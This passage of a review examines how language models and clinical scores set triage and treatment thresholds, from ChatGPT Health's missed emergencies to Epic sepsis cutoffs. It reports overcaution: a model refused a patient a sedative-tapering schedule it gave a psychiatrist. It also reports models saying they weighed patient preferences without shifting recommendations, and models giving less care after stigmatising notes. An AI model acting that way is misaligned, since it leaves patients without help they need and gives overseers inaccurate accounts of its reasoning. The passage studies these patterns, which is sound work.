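The wider set of 1,248 cases adds the textbook emergencies and five scenarios about suicidal thoughts. It also counts the borderline cases as emergencies, bringing the number of emergencies to 640. The areas fall to between 0.86 and 0.94. However, the physicians considered seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours acceptable for 448 of these, so a model that did not refer them made no error by the original standard. The wider set is more useful for recovering thresholds, which requires only the model's decisions and its own probabilities.

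### Default and instructed cost ratios

Yamin and colleagues used logistic regression to fit a cost ratio to each configuration's decisions. When the prompt stated no priorities, the ratios ranged from moderately to strongly in favour of avoiding missed emergencies. They differed between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that lowered the reasoning setting to save money could therefore change its referral threshold without editing the prompt.

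To check self-consistency, the researchers counted how many decisions matched the rule formed by the stated probability and the fitted ratio. Agreement generally ranged from 80% to 100% across models and prompts. At 80%, about 250 of the 1,248 decisions break the rule. High agreement is easier to reach under extreme instructions, since a model that refers nearly everyone will match almost any very low threshold. The fitted threshold may also differ from the one the prompt specified.

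To test instructed thresholds, the researchers told the models how heavily to weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral, using seven ratios from 100:1 to 1:100. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning followed the ratios closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even at its lowest reasoning setting. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their thresholds. Both Claude models shifted their thresholds in the right direction at every reasoning setting, but not far enough, especially at the extremes.

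How much a dampened response matters depends on the direction of the instruction. Suppose a model told to use a ratio of 100 acts on a ratio of 20. Its threshold is then 4.8% instead of 1%, which affects only patients at low risk. If it is told to use a ratio of 0.1 and acts on 0.5, its threshold is 67% instead of 91%, and it will refer many patients it would have kept out of hospital had it followed the instruction.

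Stating the threshold directly, at values from 9% to 91%, gave similar results. The kidney-screening study had tested no threshold above 33%, so this is better evidence that capable models can follow a high threshold as well as a low one. But the prompts gave the models a lot of help. The paper describes its instructions as ordinary language, yet the sample prompt includes a numerical cost for each error, a statement that the model has training in decision analysis and an instruction to minimise expected cost. A hospital could not expect the same precision from an instruction like "err on the side of caution".

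### Cutoffs fitted to local cases

Most of the models were poorly calibrated, so applying a correct threshold to their stated probabilities can produce the wrong referrals. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose its cost ratio, have clinicians review a modest sample of its own cases, and find the cutoff for the model's probabilities that would have caused the least weighted harm.

A hospital that counts a missed emergency as five times as bad as an unnecessary referral should refer patients whose true risk is above one in six. If the model's stated probability is 33% for patients whose true risk is one in six, the best cutoff is 33%, which corresponds to counting a missed emergency as twice as bad as an unnecessary referral. The hospital can apply that cutoff in software or tell the model to use the two-to-one ratio.

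The second option makes an audit harder because the instructed ratio is no longer the hospital's policy. An auditor who found "2" in the prompt and "5" in the policy document might wrongly report an error, so the hospital needs to record both numbers and the reason for the difference. This option also relies on the model to follow the ratio precisely, which the Claude models did not do. Neither option corrects the 33%, so a clinician who sees it will still overestimate the patient's risk.

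The reliability of the fitted cutoff depends on the sample. Yamin and colleagues chose their cutoffs using the same cases they used to plot the results. With only four emergency vignettes, the best cutoff under a safety-first policy depends heavily on the one the model rates least urgent. A hospital that reviewed 200 cases and found ten emergencies would have much the same problem.

### Whether a threshold explains the missed emergencies

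Yamin and colleagues attribute the product's under-triage more to an implicit preference against over-referral than to a failure to recognise emergencies. Their main evidence is that GPT-5-mini ranks patients well and responds to instructions. When they told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Its decisions also resembled the product's more closely than any other model's did.

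This is good evidence that the base model can tell these emergencies from most other cases, but weaker evidence about the threshold. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also adds false alarms. It can add none if only emergencies lie between the old threshold and the new one, which is possible with so few vignettes. But the model could also catch more emergencies without adding false alarms if the instruction made it use its probabilities more consistently.

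The default ratios do not fit the explanation well either, because every model tested, including GPT-5-mini, weighted missed emergencies more heavily than false alarms without instructions. If the product was biased against referrals, that bias did not simply come from its base model as tested here. It could have come from OpenAI's system prompt or safeguards, or from the way the Mount Sinai team asked the question.

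The researchers note that the product performed below GPT-5-mini's curve, meaning that GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies at the same false-alarm rate. The published counts show why a threshold alone is not enough. ChatGPT Health referred 50 patients without an emergency while keeping 28 asthma patients away from hospital. If it applied one threshold throughout, it must have ranked those 28 below the 50. The product referred 48% of emergencies and 10% of other patients, and a curve through that point can have an area under it of at most about 0.95. Reaching that maximum would require every emergency it missed to rank above every other patient it did not refer. If the scores followed the usual bell-shaped distributions, the area would be about 0.81.

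The original product's decisions are compatible with a high threshold, with low estimates of risk, or with both. Its probabilities would settle which, but nobody can now obtain them from the product. Yamin and colleagues could not query the version that the Mount Sinai team tested, and OpenAI has not disclosed that version's configuration. The company has since announced another product, Health in ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026).

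The two studies also offered different answer choices. ChatGPT Health could recommend seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, while the models in the reanalysis had to answer yes or no to emergency care. The benefit of going to hospital depends on the alternative. If going is worth 10 units compared with no care but only 4 compared with seeing a doctor tomorrow, and an unnecessary visit does 1 unit of harm, the treatment threshold is 9% in the first case and 20% in the second. A system whose values stay the same could therefore send a patient to hospital when asked yes or no, but not when given four options.

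Whether a patient "needs emergency care" is also partly a value judgment. If an asthma patient has a 10% chance of respiratory failure overnight, a cautious doctor would say she definitely needs emergency care, while a less cautious one might say she does not. A model that applies a strict standard of "need" would report a low probability for her, and the regression would make its threshold look safer than it is. Asking for the probability of a specific event, such as respiratory failure within 48 hours if untreated, would better separate the risk from the value judgment.

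### The answer format as a rival explanation

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", and the company told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their complete, well-organised vignettes were easier than real messages, so real performance is unlikely to be better. Both arguments are plausible, and a test with a single message cannot show which is right. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for triage by chatbots, points out that such a test also cannot show whether a system changes its advice as a patient reveals more.

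In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested the effect of answer format by giving five models an asthma emergency and asking for either a lettered option or an answer in the model's own words. Each model answered 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when choosing a letter and all 25 times when answering in its own words. The counts rose from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

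The researchers wrote those prompts themselves. With the Mount Sinai team's original wording, which also required a letter answer, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department for all 16 variants of the asthma case and all 16 of the ketoacidosis case. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been perfect on the rewritten asthma case, chose it for only 7 of the asthma variants and 9 of the ketoacidosis variants. Requiring a letter can clearly cause failures, but which models fail depends on the wording of the case. The researchers had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they could not show that the letters caused its failures.

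In a May follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the effect inside three small open models. They conclude that it probably arises when the model selects an answer, after it has read the case. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency, and measured how well these worked while the model read the vignette and just before it answered. The table gives the area under the curve for multiple choice, then free text.

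| Model | Accuracy with letters, compared with free text | While reading the case | Just before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 points lower | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 points higher | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 points higher | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

Information about urgency is present in the model while it reads but weakens before it answers. In the two Gemma models, internal features linked to the multiple-choice instructions accounted for over 91% of the measured direct influence on the answer letter, and the identified medical features contributed none.

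However, the loss of information does not explain the difference between formats, because it is about as large in free text as in multiple choice. Qwen lost the most information but did slightly better when answering with letters, while the 4B model lost the least and did much worse. The similarity between formats while the model reads the case is also partly guaranteed, since the case comes before the format instructions and the model processes the same words in the same way. When the researchers altered features linked to the format in the 4B model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed, so they do not claim to have found the cause.

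The strongest evidence against a threshold explanation is that accuracy rose from 55% to 70%, close to the free-text result, when the researchers shuffled which letter went with which option. A judgment about the relative harm of two errors should not depend on the order of the options. The 4B model's original errors had looked like a preference for less urgent care, because in 13 of the 14 cases that it got right only in free text, it had chosen "the next few weeks" for a patient who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

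That result comes from a small model and from a boundary below the emergency level, so it may not apply to ChatGPT Health. Under both explanations, the models have much of the knowledge they need, but the remedies differ. If the threshold causes the misses, stating a cost ratio should reduce them in either format. If the letters cause them, letting the model answer freely should reduce them without any ratio. An auditor could test a current product with and without letters, and with and without a 5:1 ratio, using the same patients each time. The test would need many more than two kinds of emergency, and clinicians to judge the free-text answers.

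## Which clinician failure patterns appear in AI

Either a high threshold or the lettered answer format could explain the emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed. Researchers have also proposed several reasons why a doctor might depart from her reported threshold, and each would produce a different pattern in the curve an auditor fits to her decisions. Some of these patterns also appear in tests of language models, though often with a simpler explanation.

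### Regret

A doctor may regret withholding a drug from a patient who turns out to have an embolism, or giving it to a well patient who then bleeds. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, call these regret of omission and regret of commission. If R_O and R_C stand for the strength of each, the doctor's threshold is:

Regret threshold = R_C / (R_O + R_C)

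This has the same form as the usual treatment threshold, so fear of one error acts like a change in the cost ratio. Suppose a doctor reports a cost ratio of 10 but dreads causing a bleed so much that she counts a needless treatment three times as heavily when she decides. She then acts on a ratio of 3.3, and her threshold moves from 9% to 23%. For a disease with a reported ratio of 2, the same dread moves the threshold from 33% to 60%. Both moves are 1.1 on the logit scale. In an audit, regret would therefore shift the fitted curve by the same distance for every disease without changing its slope.

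Such a doctor may not be irrational. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, argue that a choice that is irrational under one theory of rationality can be rational under another, such as one that takes regret into account. Auditors don't have to settle which theory is right, because if regret belongs in her threshold, the threshold she reports should include it.

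Language models do show an offset. In the revealed-preference study, Yamin and colleagues found that models tended to diagnose disease less readily than their reported costs implied, as fear of false alarms would predict. But the word "likely" in the decision prompt could produce the same offset. To support regret as the explanation, the offset would also have to be about the same size for all four diseases, which the study did not test. The offset can't be measured in the triage study because Yamin and colleagues did not ask those models what ratio they used by default.

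A doctor who dreads causing harm may also prefer inaction for its own sake, a tendency called omission bias. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models for it with 218 pairs of moral scenarios. In one scenario of each pair, the model decides whether to start something, and in the other, whether to stop it. A model with omission bias might advise against scheduling an operation, but also against cancelling it once it is scheduled. Eight models chose inaction in both scenarios for between 6% and 55% of pairs, depending on the model. The larger model in each family did so less often. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% in the 8-billion-parameter version and 11% in the 70-billion-parameter version.

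These rates are probably higher than random scenarios would give, since the researchers kept only scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. Inaction was also always the answer "no", so a model that tends to say "no" would look biased towards omission. A clinical version should vary which answer means inaction. An auditor could ask three questions about a patient with a 15% risk of embolism: whether to start an anticoagulant, whether to cancel one that a colleague has ordered, and whether to leave that order in place. A system with a 9% threshold should answer yes, no and yes.

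Training could make a model cautious without anything like regret. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) suggests that safety training may penalize harmful advice heavily and harmful refusals hardly at all, which would make refusal the response least likely to be penalized. In one scenario, a patient has ten days' supply of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly, and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five responses, but provided one in all five when a psychiatrist asked.

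Across five models, harm from omissions averaged 0.38 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 when a patient was asking than when a doctor was. With a second AI judge, the gap was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.36). Regret about the patient's outcome would not obviously depend on who is asking. However, the paired prompts also differed in wording and some clinical details. Gringras had predicted that the gap would grow with the amount of safety training. It did not clearly do so, but five models are too few to rule the prediction out.

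To find out whether regret itself is involved, an auditor needs a test that an ordinary cost ratio cannot pass. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) offers a starting point in a model of regret for choices between gambles. It compares two options outcome by outcome and gives each difference δ the value

Q(δ) = δ + κ × sign(δ) × |δ|^α

where κ is the strength of regret and α sets how fast it grows with the size of the difference. Suppose drug A adds ten months of life for half of patients and drug B adds nine months for half. Someone who maximises expected utility does not care whether the drugs work in the same patients or in different ones. With κ at 0.1 and α at 2, the regret model's preference for A is more than two and a half times as strong if they work in different patients (1.45 against 0.55). None of the clinical studies described here varied this.

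The term "regret" can also be misread. Wang and colleagues use it for the points a model loses by not following the best policy, and they report that this loss rises with the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Dual processing

Dual-process theories distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Djulbegovic's model, which Tsalatsanis and colleagues extend to diagnostic tests, gives intuition a weight γ between 0 and 1. The deliberate part compares expected benefit and harm as usual. The intuitive part compares the two regrets and ignores how likely the disease is. Together they give:

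Advantage of treating = (1 − γ) × [p × B − (1 − p) × H] + (γ / 2) × (R_O − R_C)

The one half gives the two regrets equal weight whatever the value of p. Setting the advantage to zero and solving for p gives the threshold:

Threshold = H / (B + H) × [1 + γ / (2 × (1 − γ)) × (R_C − R_O) / H]

When the doctor uses no intuition (γ = 0), the formula gives the ordinary treatment threshold. Suppose B is 10, H is 1, and the doctor's regret is 6 for a needless treatment and 2 for a missed case. Her threshold rises from 9% to 27% if γ is 0.5, and to 82% if γ is 0.8. A threshold above 100% means she treats nobody, and one below 0% means she treats everybody.

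The formula alone shifts the threshold but keeps it sharp. Adding random lapses, as the discrete-choice model does, makes the response shallow. Only the deliberate part responds to the probability p, so with the same amount of noise, the curve is half as steep when γ is 0.5 as when γ is 0, and a fifth as steep when γ is 0.8. When γ is 1, p has no effect.

An auditor should measure that slope rather than estimate γ. Tsalatsanis and colleagues suggest calculating γ as the relative distance between the ordinary threshold and the regret threshold, capped at 1. In the example those thresholds are 9% and 75%, so γ would be 1, where the formula no longer applies. The method also makes the model hard to refute, because it infers the weight of intuition from the gap that intuition is supposed to explain.

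ChatGPT Health's decisions look like a shallow response, in which referrals rise only gradually as urgency increases. It sent 48% of clear emergencies to the emergency department, and 22% of patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A system that consistently applied a high threshold would have sent almost none of the less urgent patients. But the gradual rise may come from pooling diseases that the product handles very differently.

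Other results fit poorly with the idea that AI decides by intuition. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that adding examination findings and test results cut over-triage of patients who could stay at home from 95% to 34%. A system that ignored probability would not respond so strongly to evidence. The same additions made no clear difference for emergencies.

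The dual-process model also predicts too little testing. In its intuitive part, the value of a test is the average of the values of treating and not treating, minus the harm of the test. That average cannot exceed the value of the better option, so a purely intuitive doctor would never order a test. Several AI models in the revealed-preference study did nearly the opposite, deferring on almost every patient under the plain prompt. Although deferring to a human differs from ordering a test, it is not a snap judgment either.

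In the triage study, reasoning helped some models follow instructed cost ratios. This does not establish that switching off a model's reasoning is equivalent to intuition, because the theory concerns how models respond to probability. Comparing the same model's slopes at several reasoning settings would be a better test. The auditor should first average several elicited probabilities for each patient, because noise in the stated probability also flattens the curve.

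### Ambiguity aversion

A doctor may know that a patient's risk is 9%, or only that studies put it between 2% and 20%. People averse to ambiguity dislike the second situation even if the average risk is the same. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, work out how this aversion affects medical decision thresholds.

Suppose B is 10 and H is 1, and the risk is either 2% or 20%. Treating gains 1.2 units on average if the risk is 20% and loses 0.78 if it is 2%. A doctor who is neutral about ambiguity averages the two risks and treats if the result is above 9%. An ambiguity-averse doctor gives more weight to the scenario in which patients fare worse, here the 20% one. If she counts each unit double in that scenario, she should treat once she thinks there is about a 25% chance that the risk is 20%, which is an average risk of 6.4%.

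Vagueness about the diagnosis therefore lowers the treatment threshold. In Sevim and Felder's model, it also lowers the testing and test-treatment thresholds, although the range between them may widen or narrow. Vagueness about whether the treatment will work raises the treatment threshold, because treating then adds to the uncertainty. An audit can look for this pattern by replacing a single number in the case with a range and checking whether the treatment threshold falls when the range is for the probability of disease and rises when it is for the chance that treatment works.

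The evidence on people is mixed. Attema, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2018), in *Ambiguity preferences for health*, found that people were more pessimistic under ambiguity than under known risks when they faced health losses, but not gains. A review, *Managing diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, describes a survey in which physicians who expected patients to react badly to ambiguous information were more likely to withhold an intervention when the diagnosis was uncertain. That goes against the model's prediction for diagnostic ambiguity, but these physicians may have been protecting patients from worry rather than acting on their own aversion to ambiguity.

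*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered small language models a bet on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or the same bet on an urn with 50 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do, which can look like extreme aversion to ambiguity. But the prize was the same for both urns, so a model that assigned red the same probability in each lost nothing by always choosing the known one. The result shows a consistent way of breaking ties, but not how much worse the known bet would have to be before the model switched, which determines a shift in a threshold.

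Models also behave differently when a prompt supplies a probability, as ambiguity aversion predicts. In the revealed-preference study, however, even supplying the model's own earlier estimate changed its decisions, and ambiguity aversion does not explain why they became more consistent. A cleaner test would compare "the risk is 11%" with "studies put the risk at 2% or 20%, with equal support for each" in otherwise identical prompts.

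### Cues that go unmentioned

The general practitioners in the cholesterol study often misjudged which facts had influenced them. If a cue influences an AI system in a way its elicited probabilities don't capture, the system will decide differently for patients with the same elicited probability. An auditor can test for this by adding a term for the cue to the regression. If the term shows a difference, the auditor should check whether the system's report mentions the cue.

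In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether stigmatising language in medical notes changes what models recommend. Clinical experts wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 phrases with versions that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" that his pain is still a 10. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four levels of care. For sickle cell pain, these ranged from a non-opioid painkiller to a high dose of an opioid. The researchers also varied details such as name, age, sex and race, giving each model 1,920 prompts per condition.

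All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care after reading stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising sentence changed their decisions significantly, and more sentences had a larger effect. Language that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms affected treatment most. Decisions changed most for fibromyalgia, which no laboratory test can confirm, and least for sickle cell disease. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their decisions the most, and GLM-5 the least.

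Huang and colleagues first ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Turning up reasoning in the most affected model for each condition reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having the model rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding worked less well. They conclude that models struggle to identify the language that influences them. This suggests that the cue went unacknowledged, but the study does not show it directly because they did not ask the models which parts of the note had affected their decisions.

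The study also cannot show that a threshold moved, because the researchers did not ask the models for probabilities. A model given "is insisting" may assign severe pain a lower probability and apply the same threshold as before. Every model's score fell on the study's other measure, a questionnaire on attitudes towards the patient. This hints at a change in probability, because the questions include how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort or abuse drugs. Some of the replacement phrases changed the facts. "Sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", and a doctor might reasonably treat those two patients differently. An auditor could ask for the probability with each version of the note and use only replacements that carry the same information.

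The triage vignettes also included a remark by family or friends playing down the symptoms. In borderline cases, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that this anchoring remark raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. The remark may have made the product less stable rather than simply raising its referral threshold, since a higher threshold should have moved nearly all the shifts it caused in that direction. In clear cases the remark had no significant effect.

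Other models differ in how they respond to these remarks. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 was particularly inconsistent on the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies when the anchoring remark was present, while GPT-5.2 was unaffected. They also point out that, when the asthma case came without test results, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in the reference version but in none of the other 15 variants. Each variant had only one response, so this could be luck. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports a different kind of anchoring, on the patient's main complaint, when a triage case unfolds in steps.

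Race and sex had no significant effect on ChatGPT Health's triage. It under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the data are compatible with a range from about 8 percentage points fewer errors for Black patients to 14 points more. In ketoacidosis cases that included test results, it under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. In the stigma study, too, patients' demographic details had far less effect than the wording of the notes.

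Existing data could show whether these cues move thresholds. Yamin and colleagues have published each model's probability and decision for every variant of the triage vignettes, along with the case details. They report a single cost ratio for each configuration and prompt, but a reanalysis could add a term for each cue to the regression. The patients come from few distinct scenarios, so the reanalysis should compare variants of the same scenario.

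### Patient values

Departing from a standard threshold is sometimes good medicine, because patients differ in how they weigh clots against bleeds. A system that is supposed to respect patients' preferences would be at fault if its threshold didn't change with them.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four models on one cancer case and one heart case. Each case ended either with a statement of what the patient wanted, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller", or with no preference. Eight of the 12 statements should make treatment either more or less aggressive. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

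| Model | Rating with no preference | Average shift (points) | Preferences followed in the expected direction (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 |

The models reported acknowledging the patient's values every time. Basu contrasts this with shifts of only "3% to 7%" of the maximum and calls the difference a form of misalignment. But the study's sensitivity index, which already divides the shift by the four-point range, runs from 13% to 27%. The lower figures seem to come from dividing by that range a second time.

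Even the 27% shift understates how much the model responded. Four statements call for more aggressive care, four for less, and four for neither. A model that moved to the end of the scale for every relevant preference and stayed put for the rest would average only 33%. DeepSeek-R1 moved about four fifths as far as that, and Gemini 3 Pro about two fifths, though some of this movement came from preferences that should not have mattered. A smaller shift is not necessarily a fault, because going to the extreme every time would be bad medicine.

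The direction in which recommendations shift is better evidence, and three of the four models failed to shift in the expected direction for two or three of the eight preferences. Some of those expectations are debatable. The study counts a model as wrong if it does not recommend more aggressive care for a patient who says that cost is no concern, but the best treatment for that patient may not be aggressive. The models' acknowledgements of preferences are weak evidence because the prompt told them to take preferences into account and required them to fill in a field saying whether they had. When GPT-5.2 had to list the patient's values before deciding, its recommendations on the heart case shifted slightly less than they did without that step.

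The study used two cases, ran each once and elicited no probabilities, so it can't show whether any threshold moved by the right amount. A numerical preference would allow that test. In the rivaroxaban example, the treatment threshold is 5.9% for a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, and 3.0% for one who thinks it is half as bad. An auditor could put each view in the patient's own words and check whether the operative threshold halves. Capable models in the triage study followed numerical cost ratios closely, which gives some reason for optimism, but they received those ratios as instructions rather than as a patient's remarks.

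### Fatigue and a recent bad outcome

A doctor may decide less carefully at the end of a night shift than at the start. A doctor whose last patient died of a missed embolism may treat the next few patients at a much lower risk than usual. In an audit, fatigue might appear as a slope that becomes shallower over the shift, and the effect of the recent death as an offset that fades with time.

A long conversation may change how a language model handles the next case, even though the model doesn't get tired. A bad outcome described earlier in the conversation may also affect it. The studies by Yamin and colleagues cannot show either effect, because they ran each query in a separate conversation. To test for both, an auditor could present the same vignettes at the start of a conversation and after 50 other patients, with and without a message reporting that an earlier patient had died after being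 sent home. The auditor should also try a message reporting a death from needless treatment. Regret-like behaviour would move the threshold in opposite directions after the two messages, while general disruption would flatten the slope after both.

If the earlier patient came from the same clinic, the death might also be evidence that the disease is common there. A model that raised its estimate of the next patient's risk for that reason would be changing its probability, not its threshold, so the auditor needs to elicit the probability at the same point in the conversation. In a related approach, *Sparks of Rationality* steers models towards sadness and repeats the urn bets. But sadness can't make models much more cautious when they already choose the known urn almost every time.

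### Where the comparison fails

Doctors in the sore-throat trial learned to estimate probabilities better but prescribed as before, whereas several language models became far more consistent once the prompt contained a probability. The comparison is imperfect because the doctors had to produce the better estimates themselves, while the models were given a number. Still, a hospital can include a probability in every prompt, which may remove much of a model's inconsistency but may also move its threshold, as happened in the revealed-preference study.

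Another difference from clinicians is that some of these failures are weaker in larger or more capable models. In the kidney-screening study, the strongest model's threshold hardly changed with the wording of the rule, and omission bias was weaker in larger models. A hospital can sometimes fix a problem by replacing the model or raising its reasoning setting, remedies that don't exist for a doctor. But capability does not remove every effect of wording, since stigmatising notes changed the recommendations of nine recent models.

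A similar pattern in clinicians and AI does not establish a similar cause, partly because a fitted curve has only a position and a slope, and many mechanisms can change either one. A steady offset could come from regret, a sincere value judgment, training that penalizes bad advice more than silence, biased probabilities, or the word "likely" in a prompt. Language models also learn from text by and about doctors, so a model could reproduce the decisions of doctors who fear lawsuits or dislike certain patients without having anything that works like fear or dislike.

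The cause matters because it determines the remedy. If the caution comes from safety training, telling the model that a doctor is asking may reduce it. If it comes from the word "likely", an explicit question about treatment should help, whoever is asking. If it is a value judgment, stating the relative harms of overtreatment and undertreatment should change it. An auditor can test these changes one at a time on the same cases. A change that removes the offset is better evidence about its cause than any resemblance to clinicians.

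| Explanation | Mark in an audit | Tests of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Same logit offset for every disease, slope unchanged | Offset present, but prompt wording or training could explain it; no clinical test of regret itself among these studies |
| Dual processing | Shallow slope, little use of tests | Mixed: ChatGPT Health's referrals rise gradually with urgency, but it responds to test results, and other models often defer |
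| Ambiguity aversion | Threshold differs between a range and a single number | Strong preference for known odds in small models; supplied numbers change clinical decisions, for unclear reasons |
| Unmentioned cues | Different decisions at the same elicited probability | Stigmatising notes and anchoring remarks change decisions; race and sex effects uncertain; effect on thresholds unmeasured |
| Patient values ignored | Threshold does not move with preferences | Partly contradicted: all four models shifted, three of them not always in the expected direction |
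| Fatigue, recent bad outcome | Slope or threshold changes during a session | Not tested in the studies described here |

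## Applying the threshold outside the model

A hospital can avoid many of these problems by having ordinary software, rather than the model, check whether the model's score reaches a cutoff. The software applies the same cutoff to every patient, and a stricter cutoff never lets more cases through, as Moon found when software screened small models' answers. But the software guarantees only that the comparison is correct. An alert can still appear at the wrong level of risk, and a doctor can still ignore it.

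### When the score is not a probability

Suppose a hospital documents a treatment threshold of 10%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 9, but the model is badly calibrated and its score is always twice the patient's true risk. When the score reaches 10%, the software acts at a true risk of 5%, which would be right for a cost ratio of 19. Every decision can still follow the documented rule, so an auditor who checked only threshold adherence would find nothing wrong. To find the true risk at which the software acts, the auditor has to measure what proportion of patients with scores close to the cutoff have the disease.

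Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the best-studied case. Epic, whose electronic records system many US hospitals use, sells a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. They tested version 2 of the model at nine hospitals in the northeastern US. At every cutoff they set, at most half the patients who scored above it had sepsis.

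The same score also means different things at different health systems. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had fitted version 2 to its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a cutoff of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37. At those cutoffs, 13% of the flagged patients at Michigan and 25% at Emory had sepsis.

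These percentages are averages over everyone above the cutoff, so the risk for a patient exactly at the cutoff is normally lower. Epic had recommended a score of 25 as the cutoff for a first evaluation. In Tuttle, Maas and colleagues' *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), 14.5% of the patients who reached that score had sepsis. Someone who read the score as a 25% risk would infer a cost ratio of 3, but the ratio implied by the cutoff is probably above 6.

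Even a well-calibrated score may give the probability of the wrong event. At every cutoff Dutta and colleagues tried, more flagged patients met the research definition of sepsis than met the definitions used for hospital quality reporting or public health surveillance. Epic trained the model on the research definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians and found that the onset time under that definition differed from when clinicians would start treatment. A hospital that wants to know when to give antibiotics would need a score for that decision.

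### Changes in patients and software

A score that was accurate when the hospital installed it can become inaccurate even if the cutoff stays the same. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and one patient's signs are equally common in people with and without it. The signs are uninformative, so the patient's risk is 10%. If an outbreak ends and only 5% of patients have the disease, the next patient with the same signs still scores 10% but has a true risk of 5%. Software with a documented threshold of 10% then acts at a true risk of 5%. If the disease had instead become twice as common, the software would not act until the true risk reached 20%.

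In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from version 1 of Epic's model at a fixed cutoff of 6. From three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported getting too many.

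That increase could have happened without the threshold moving. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and a correct threshold should flag more of them. The threshold moved only if a score of 6 now meant a different risk of sepsis, which the study did not measure. A jump in alerts is therefore a reason to check calibration again.

Updates can change the score's scale. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic recommended a cutoff of 6 for version 1. The recommended cutoff for version 2 was 25. At the hospitals Tuttle and colleagues studied, a quarter of patients reached 13 or more on version 2, so a hospital there that updated but kept the cutoff at 6 would have flagged more than a quarter of its patients. Version 2 outperformed version 1 at all four health systems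 in the 2026 comparison, but it needed a new cutoff.

### How hospitals and researchers choose the cutoff

Decision analysis would set the cutoff from the benefits and harms of acting on an alert. The sepsis studies mostly used other rules. Dutta and colleagues reported, among others, the cutoff with the best balance between sensitivity and specificity, which usually means the largest sum of the two. This sounds neutral, but it contains a cost ratio. If a share π of patients have the disease, one extra point of sensitivity is worth π × B and one lost point of specificity costs (1 − π) × H. Counting the points equally makes sense only when these amounts are equal, which requires

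Cost ratio = B / H = (1 − π) / π

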